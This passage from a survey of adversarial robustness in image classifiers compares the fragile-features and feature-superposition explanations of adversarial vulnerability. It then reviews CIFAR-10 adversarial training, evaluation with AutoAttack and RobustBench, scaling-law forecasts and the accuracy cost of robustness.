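Li and colleagues also question the robust dataset, because networks trained on it did badly against AutoAttack, a standard combination of strong attacks. With an L-infinity budget of 4/255, robust accuracy was 12.4% in one set-up and 3.5% in another. But on CIFAR-10 that budget allows changes with an L2 length of up to 0.87, well beyond the 0.5 that Ilyas and colleagues tested. At an L2 budget of 0.5, Li and colleagues measured 18.9%, close to the original 21.9%, so the stronger attack didn't remove the modest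 robustness found in the first study.

### Interference between stored features

The superposition account places the weakness in how a network stores features, whatever the features are. A hidden layer represents each feature as a direction, and when the features outnumber the dimensions, these directions can't all be at right angles. Reading off feature j then gives

a_j + sum over the other features i of (a_i × overlap between i and j)

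where a_i is how active feature i is, and the overlap is the cosine of the angle between the two directions. Suppose a feature overlaps by 0.1 with each of 100 others. On an ordinary image only a few of those are active, so the error is small. An attacker who raises all 100 by 0.05 adds 100 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.5, while random changes of the same size would typically add or subtract only 0.05. This is the arithmetic of the 2014 linear argument, applied to internal features instead of pixels.

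*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) proposed the link between superposition and vulnerability to adversarial examples. As superposition formed in small networks, they became more than three times as vulnerable. The researchers were hesitant to say how much this matters in practice.

Gorton and Lewis extended those experiments with networks that squeeze 100 features into 20 hidden units. Vulnerability rose with superposition, except for a dip where features settle into opposite pairs. In an example they examined closely, the ordinary network had about twice as much interference between features as the adversarially trained one. Adversarially trained networks were often more robust than their level of superposition would predict, so the arrangement of the features must matter as well as their number.

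Gorton and Lewis had to estimate superposition in ResNet18 indirectly, by training sparse autoencoders, which approximate a layer's activations using a few features from a large dictionary. These approximations were more accurate for adversarially trained networks. They take this as a sign of less superposition and could think of no other explanation. But on Ilyas and colleagues' account, adversarial training could make a network discard fragile features, which would leave it fewer features to store and so reduce interference. The ResNet18 result is therefore compatible with either account.

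They also counted active features. In the last stage of ResNet18, clean images activated an average of 126 features and images altered by projected gradient descent activated 351, as the interference account predicts. However, images altered by the fast gradient sign method activated only 128. Either that attack was much less effective here, or an attack can work without activating many extra features.

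Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) ran a cleaner test with an artificial task in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*. Each input contains evidence for several classes, and the correct label is the class with the most total evidence. A small linear network has to compress this evidence into a limited number of dimensions. Because the rule is known, the researchers could check whether a perturbation had changed the correct label or only the network's answer.

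With as many dimensions as classes, 1,000 attack attempts produced no adversarial examples. With a third as many dimensions, attacks succeeded, and the perturbations that projected gradient descent found closely matched those predicted from the overlaps, with cosine similarities between 0.92 and 0.97. The data contained no fragile patterns, so interference alone was enough to make these networks vulnerable.

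The same task provides another explanation of transfer. Networks tend to arrange features so that the ones that often occur together interfere less. When the inputs were independent, networks with different random starts arranged them differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred. When classes were correlated in pairs, 33% transferred. When a single pattern of correlation linked all the classes, the networks learned nearly the same arrangement, and 98% transferred.

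Stevinson and colleagues also trained vision transformers on photographs, with a narrow layer before the output. They used the overlaps to predict how an attack from one class to another would affect the scores of the remaining classes. On CIFAR-10, the correlation between predicted and actual effects was 0.89 when the narrow layer had two dimensions and 0.16 when it had ten. The two-dimensional network was only 58.7% accurate, compared with 89.3% for the ten-dimensional one, so the prediction worked better in the less realistic network. Without a narrow layer, stronger weight decay reduced the effective number of dimensions from 29 to 6 and raised the correlation from 0.14 to 0.79. These correlations describe the side effects of an attack, not how small a perturbation can succeed. The researchers call superposition a sufficient but not a necessary cause of vulnerability.

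### What would separate the accounts

| Observation | Fragile patterns in the data | Interference in the network |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks transfer between networks | Networks learn the same patterns | Similar data leads to similar overlaps |
| A robust dataset gives some robustness | It contains fewer fragile patterns | There may be fewer features to store |
| Networks learn from relabelled images | Predicted | Needs a further assumption |
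| Compressed networks fail on the artificial task | Not explained | Predicted |
| Black and white images with wrong labels | Not explained | Not explained |

The relabelling result is the hardest to explain by interference. Suppose an attack makes a bird look like a cat to a network by activating many features that have nothing to do with cats. A new network could learn to associate those features with "cat", but this wouldn't help it recognise ordinary cats, which don't have them. Gorton and Lewis answer that the perturbations combine interfering features that are themselves useful. They may be right, but then the perturbations contain information about the target class, as Ilyas and colleagues claimed.

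The accounts disagree most clearly about what would happen if a network had room to store every feature separately. If fragility belongs to patterns in the data, the network would remain vulnerable because those patterns would still improve its accuracy, whereas if fragility comes from crowding, it would become robust without giving up any useful feature. Researchers could decide between the accounts by reducing interference in an image classifier, keeping its training data and accuracy the same, and measuring the smallest perturbation that fools it. Gorton and Lewis say they have no way to control superposition in real networks, and the narrow layer in the vision transformers controls it only immediately before the output.

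Researchers could already run a smaller experiment by attacking a compressed network on the artificial task, relabelling the inputs with the fixed-shift version of the 2019 procedure, and training a second network, with enough dimensions, on the relabelled inputs. If the second network learned only the shifted labels, interference alone couldn't reproduce the result with photographs. If it did well on the true labels, the relabelling experiment would no longer count as evidence for fragile patterns in the data.

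## Training networks to resist: CIFAR-10 results from 2017 to 2026

Defenders can try to train away a network's sensitive directions without knowing what causes them. Most researchers measure progress on one test, CIFAR-10 with an L-infinity budget of 8/255, which lets an attacker change every pixel value by up to 8 brightness steps. A perturbation that uses the full budget has an L2 length of 1.74, about ten times the average distance at which Carlini and Wagner found errors on their undefended CIFAR-10 network. RobustBench, a public leaderboard for defences, lists an ordinary network that classifies 94.78% of clean images correctly and 0.00% of attacked ones.

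### Minimising the worst case

In 2014, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy had started from an attack and trained on what it produced. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, started from the goal:

minimise over θ: average over images of [largest loss(θ, x + r, y) for any r within the budget]

The attacker solves the inner problem of finding the largest loss, while the defender chooses weights that keep that loss small, which is the outer problem. If the largest loss for an image is close to zero, no perturbation within the budget can change its label.

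For the inner problem they use projected gradient descent, which repeats a small version of the fast gradient sign step:

new x = project(old x + α sign(g))

Here g is the gradient of the loss at the old x and α is the step size. If a pixel value has moved more than ε from its original value, the projection moves it back to that limit. The search starts from a random point within the budget.

On CIFAR-10, they trained against an attack that took seven steps of 2 brightness levels each and could change a pixel value by at most 8. Ignoring the random start, a value of 100 can rise to 102, 104, 106 and 108, where the limit stops it from rising further. If the gradient changes sign, the value moves back down. The fast gradient sign method would move it to 108 or 92 in a single step.

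After each attack, the program updates the weights on the attacked images as if they were fixed training data, even though the same attack may produce different images once the weights change. By Danskin's theorem, a classic result in optimisation, the update still uses the correct gradient if the attack has found the true maximum of the loss, because a small change in the perturbation there can't raise the loss to first order. The theorem doesn't strictly apply to ReLU networks or to approximate attacks, but the loss on attacked images still fell steadily during training.

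The loss has many separate peaks within the budget, which could make the inner problem hard to solve. Mądry and colleagues ran the attack from 100,000 random starting points around each of several test images. The resulting perturbations were nearly at right angles to each other, but their losses were almost the same. They conjectured that no other attack based on the gradients of the loss would do much better.

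These are the results for their CIFAR-10 network:

| Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 87.3% |
| One full sign step | 56.1% |
| Projected gradient descent, 7 steps | 50.0% |
| Projected gradient descent, 20 steps | 45.8% |
| 7 steps, on a separately trained copy | 64.2% |
| 7 steps, on an ordinarily trained network | 86.0% |

Images made to fool an ordinary network hardly affected this one, so adversarial training had removed most of the sensitivity the two networks might have shared. The method did even better on MNIST, with 89.3% accuracy under the strongest attack at a budget of 0.3.

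Accuracy under any one attack is only an upper limit on robust accuracy, but for this network the estimate was close. AutoAttack, the stronger combination of attacks that researchers now use, gives 44.04% for the version on RobustBench.

### When single-step training only seems to work

A network trained on single-step adversarial examples can reduce its training loss in two ways. It can move the decision boundary away from the images, or it can change how its outputs vary near them so that a single step no longer causes an error. The second is a form of gradient masking, in which adversarial examples still exist but the gradients no longer lead to them.

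For example, suppose the correct class's lead is 1 − 6t(1 − t), where t is the share of the budget used in the attack direction. The lead is 1 at the original image, where t = 0, and starts to fall as t increases. The fast gradient sign method therefore uses the whole budget in one step, reaching t = 1, where the lead is 1 again and the label hasn't changed. An attack that moves a quarter of the way at a time reaches a lead of −0.125 after its first step, which changes the label.

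Mądry and colleagues found that, at larger perturbation budgets, networks trained on fast gradient sign examples had no resistance to projected gradient descent. The networks had overfitted to the narrow set of perturbations that the single-step attack produces.

*Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) gives figures for several kinds of single-step training on CIFAR-10, at a budget of 12/255:

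| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign method | 80.23% | 0.00% |
| The same, from a random start (RS-FGSM) | 61.65% | 0.00% |
| The same, with stronger noise (N-FGSM) | 62.56% | 30.17% |
| The paper's own variant | 71.12% | 32.13% |

Clean accuracy alone would favor the first network. But single-step training does not always fail. With a budget of 2/255, where the loss is closer to linear, the plain method kept 74.72% accuracy under AutoAttack. On CIFAR-100, *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports 22.68% for the single-step method N-FGSM at 8/255, close to the 23.78% for ten-step training. At 32/255, N-FGSM fell to 0.00%, while ten-step training kept 4.13%.

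### Penalising the Jacobian

Adversarial training attacks every image at every pass, which takes a lot of computation. Another approach takes less computation: lower average-case sensitivity, in the hope that worst-case sensitivity will fall too. Jakubovitz and Giryes (2018) tried this in *Improving DNN Robustness to Adversarial Attacks using Jacobian Regularization*. After ordinary training, they ran a second phase with the Frobenius norm of the logit Jacobian added to the loss as a penalty.

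Their justification starts from DeepFool's formula for a flat boundary, in which the distance is the correct class's lead divided by the length of the difference between two rows of the Jacobian. That length is at most √2 times the Frobenius norm F, so to first order

distance to the nearest boundary ≥ smallest lead / (√2 F)

With a lead of 3 and F = 2, the boundary is at least 1.06 away. They measured the effect with the DeepFool score, the average perturbation length divided by the image's length. The adversarial training in this table follows the 2014 method:

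| Training | MNIST, clean | MNIST, score | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.08% | 0.207 | 88.79% | 0.0121 |
| Adversarial | 99.03% | 0.224 | 88.88% | 0.0123 |
| Jacobian penalty | 98.44% | 0.342 | 89.16% | 0.0342 |
| Both | 98% | 0.363 | 88.49% | 0.0603 |

The penalty nearly tripled the score on CIFAR-10 without reducing clean accuracy. It also helped against the fast gradient sign method, and against JSMA on CIFAR-10. Against JSMA on MNIST, a penalty on the gradient of the loss did better.

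However, the distance grew much less than the sensitivity fell. On MNIST, the average Frobenius norm dropped from 0.14 to 0.0315, a factor of 4.4, while the DeepFool score rose by a factor of 1.7. This is probably because shrinking all the logits lowers the penalty without moving the boundary.

The three attacks in these tests are also the early ones, which miss adversarial examples that later attacks find. Even at face value, the CIFAR-10 result falls short of the standard budget, which allows a change of up to 8 brightness steps per pixel value. For an image whose pixel values have a root mean square of 0.5, a score of 0.0342 is a change of about 4 steps per value if the perturbation is evenly spread.

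Some related defences did poorly under stronger evaluation. The 2020 edition of RobustBench lists Jacobian Adversarially Regularized Networks with 93.79% clean accuracy and 0.26% under AutoAttack. This method differs from the 2018 penalty, so the result is only indirect evidence against that penalty. A defence that penalises curvature had 83.11% clean accuracy and 38.50% under AutoAttack. The difference makes sense, because the slope can change within the perturbation budget and penalising curvature limits that change.

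In *Towards Robust Deep Neural Networks*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2018) compute a box for each training image that contains every output the network could produce within the budget, and they penalise the box's volume. They report results competitive with methods that train against attacks. Volume is an odd choice, because a box can be very long in one direction and still have a small volume if it is short in another. A rectangle with sides of 0.01 and 100 has the same area as a square with sides of 1.

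### A common test

Researchers used to choose the attacks for testing their own defences, and a weak attack makes any defence look strong. AutoAttack removes most of that choice. It runs four attacks with fixed settings, including modified versions of projected gradient descent and a random search that uses no gradients and so still works when a defence masks them. An image counts as correct only if the network withstands all four. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) report in *RobustBench* that a large study using AutoAttack found almost every defence less robust than first reported.

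The leaderboard accepts only models that meet certain restrictions, because a fixed set of attacks can't reliably test every design. Its organisers also invite adaptive attacks, which researchers build for one particular defence.

MeanSparse, a recent entry, shows why defenses need to be tested with attacks adapted to them as well as with AutoAttack. It adds an operation to an already trained network that removes small variations in its activations. In RobustBench's April 2026 listing, this raises accuracy under AutoAttack from 73.71% to 75.28%. But under an adapted attack, which replaces the added operation with a smooth approximation when computing gradients, accuracy is 73.10%, lower than the unmodified network's 73.71%. On CIFAR-100, RobustBench likewise lists 44.78% under AutoAttack and 42.25% under the adapted attack, compared with 42.66% for the unmodified network. The improvement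 was gradient masking, and the leaderboard's column for potentially unreliable evaluations doesn't flag either entry. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, still calls MeanSparse the most robust CIFAR-10 model, at 75.28%.

### From 44% to 74%

The following entries from RobustBench trace the progress at 8/255:

| Year | Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Projected gradient descent | 87.14% | 44.04% |
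| 2019 | TRADES loss (budget 7.9/255) | 84.92% | 53.08% |
| 2019 | Extra unlabelled images | 89.69% | 59.53% |
| 2020 | Larger network, CIFAR-10 images only | 85.29% | 57.14% |
| 2020 | The same network, extra images | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| 2024 | Still larger network, 300 million synthetic images | 93.68% | 73.71% |

Progress has been slower without extra data. *Revisiting Residual Networks for Adversarial Robustness* (Huang, 2023) traces a rise in accuracy on attacked images from 44.04% to 60.07%, through the TRADES loss (which balances performance on clean images against performance on attacked ones), stopping training early, larger networks and data augmentation. The paper reaches 61.10% by redesigning the network.

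Plain adversarial training hasn't improved much on its own. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) uses it as a baseline and reports 87.57% accuracy on clean images and 48.18% in its hardest test. Nearly all of the remaining progress therefore came from what researchers added to plain adversarial training.

Of the additions, extra data has the clearest evidence, because the two entries from 2020 share an architecture. The additional images raised clean accuracy by about 6 percentage points and robust accuracy by about 9. More recent networks use synthetic images from a generative model trained on CIFAR-10. RobustBench doesn't count these as extra data, even when there are 300 million of them.

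The result in the last row comes from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024). It was still first on the leaderboard in April 2026.

### Would more computing be enough?

Bartoldson and colleagues wanted to know whether this problem would yield to larger networks and more data. They trained networks with 6 million to 316 million weights on up to 100 million synthetic images of varying quality, 233 combinations in all, and fitted the loss with a formula of this form:

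loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

N is the number of weights and D is the number of training images. As both grow, the first two terms approach zero, leaving only E. Better synthetic images reduce both B and E.

The fit indicated that the previous best network, with 267 million weights, was too large for the amount of data it was trained on. A network with 79 million weights, trained with the same amount of computation, reached 71.59%, about one percentage point higher.

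Even with perfect synthetic images, robust accuracy is predicted to level off near 90%. Reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips of 2024. The study's best network took a little over 10²¹ operations.

The 90% figure is a rough guess because it extrapolates across almost nine orders of magnitude from one family of networks and one way of training them. There is better evidence that the computation needed rises steeply, since moderate gains already required far more of it. Each training step with a ten-step attack takes about nine times as much computation as an ordinary step.

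### Images that mislead people too

Bartoldson and colleagues suspected that some attacked images no longer match their labels. Their best network misclassified 2,629 of the 10,000 test images under AutoAttack. Three members of the research team and GPT-4 tried to name the object in each of those attacked images.

On average, people gave the original label for about 64% of these attacked images. They did considerably better on the clean versions, so the perturbation caused some of the errors, not just the small image size. If people labeled the other 7,371 attacked images perfectly, their accuracy on the whole test would be 90.46%.

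The researchers called an attacked image valid if at least two of the four raters, or one with high confidence, gave it the original label. They found 727 invalid images. In 39% of these, the network and most of the raters made the same mistake, because the perturbation had produced a recognisable object of another class. The rest showed no clear object. Removing the invalid images raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49% and the estimate for people to 96.46%.

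Those 727 images aren't adversarial examples in the usual sense. An attack can fool an ordinary network with perturbations far too small to change what the picture shows, but to fool a robust network it has to use perturbations that people respond to as well.

The researchers note that the human figure closely matches the predicted plateau of 90%. The match may be partly luck. The attack targeted one network, and attacking a stronger network might produce more images that mislead people, which would lower the human figure. Three raters from the same team are also a small sample. But the study makes a good case that 100% is the wrong target at this budget.

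### The cost in ordinary accuracy

Papers on defences usually report clean and robust accuracy without saying how well the same network would have done with ordinary training. Bunzel collected that comparison for the models on RobustBench:

| Test | Models | Mean clean accuracy | Mean robust accuracy | Mean loss against a matched ordinary network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L2 budget 0.5 | 20 | 91.79% | 76.36% | 3.50 points |
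| CIFAR-10, L-infinity 8/255 | 98 | 87.49% | 53.44% | 7.59 points |
| ImageNet, L-infinity 4/255 | 30 | 73.12% | 46.69% | 8.52 points |
| CIFAR-100, L-infinity 8/255 | 38 | 66.61% | 32.12% | 17.47 points |

About half of the matches are to a related architecture rather than the same one. With exact matches only, the loss on the main CIFAR-10 test is 7.92 points, so the approximation makes little difference there. On CIFAR-100, the loss falls to 13.96 points. Many of the ordinary networks come from older papers and were trained only on the standard images. Robust networks trained on millions of extra images would probably look worse against ordinary networks that were also trained on them.

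Mądry and colleagues attribute the loss of accuracy to limited network capacity. A simple boundary may separate two sets of points, but one that also stays outside a small box around every point has to bend much more. Very small networks trained against projected gradient descent gave every image the same label, although the same networks learned to classify images under ordinary training. Adversarial training lowered their larger CIFAR-10 network's accuracy on unmodified images from 95.2% to 87.3%.

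Ilyas and colleagues argue that a robust network must lose some accuracy, because it has to give up fragile patterns that do predict the label. Another possible cause is that some attacked images also mislead people, so their original labels may no longer fit. Bartoldson and colleagues found preliminary signs that attacks during training produce such images too, which would teach the network wrong labels.

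The 2020 comparison suggests that part of the loss in clean accuracy comes from too little data, since extra images raised clean accuracy from 85.29% to 91.10% without reducing robustness. This is consistent with the account based on fragile patterns, because a network with more data may also learn to use the robust ones better. More data has not closed the gap, however. The ten most robust CIFAR-10 models average 93.65% on clean images, 5.85 points below the best ordinary classifier.

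### Models without adversarial training

Ordinary progress in image recognition hasn't removed the vulnerability to adversarial examples. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) compares many image classifiers on several qualities besides accuracy. Nearly all models without robust training fell below 10% accuracy under AutoAttack. Because these scores were too close together to rank the models, the researchers used a milder combination of the fast gradient sign method and projected gradient descent for their main comparison. They also cite criticism that AutoAttack's perturbations are easy to detect, though detection might help a defender without correcting the classifier's answer.

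The study by Bartoldson and colleagues gives only limited evidence about vision-language models, which answer questions about images in words. GPT-4 gave the original label for 44.12% of the 2,629 attacked images, fewer than people did, although the attack had targeted a different network. GPT-4 didn't classify the clean versions, so it's unclear how much of its error came from the perturbations and how much from the difficulty of naming objects in 32-by-32-pixel images. An attack using such a model's own gradients would be a much harder test. Adversarial training may also be a poor defense for models of that size, since it multiplies the already very large amount of computation needed to train them.
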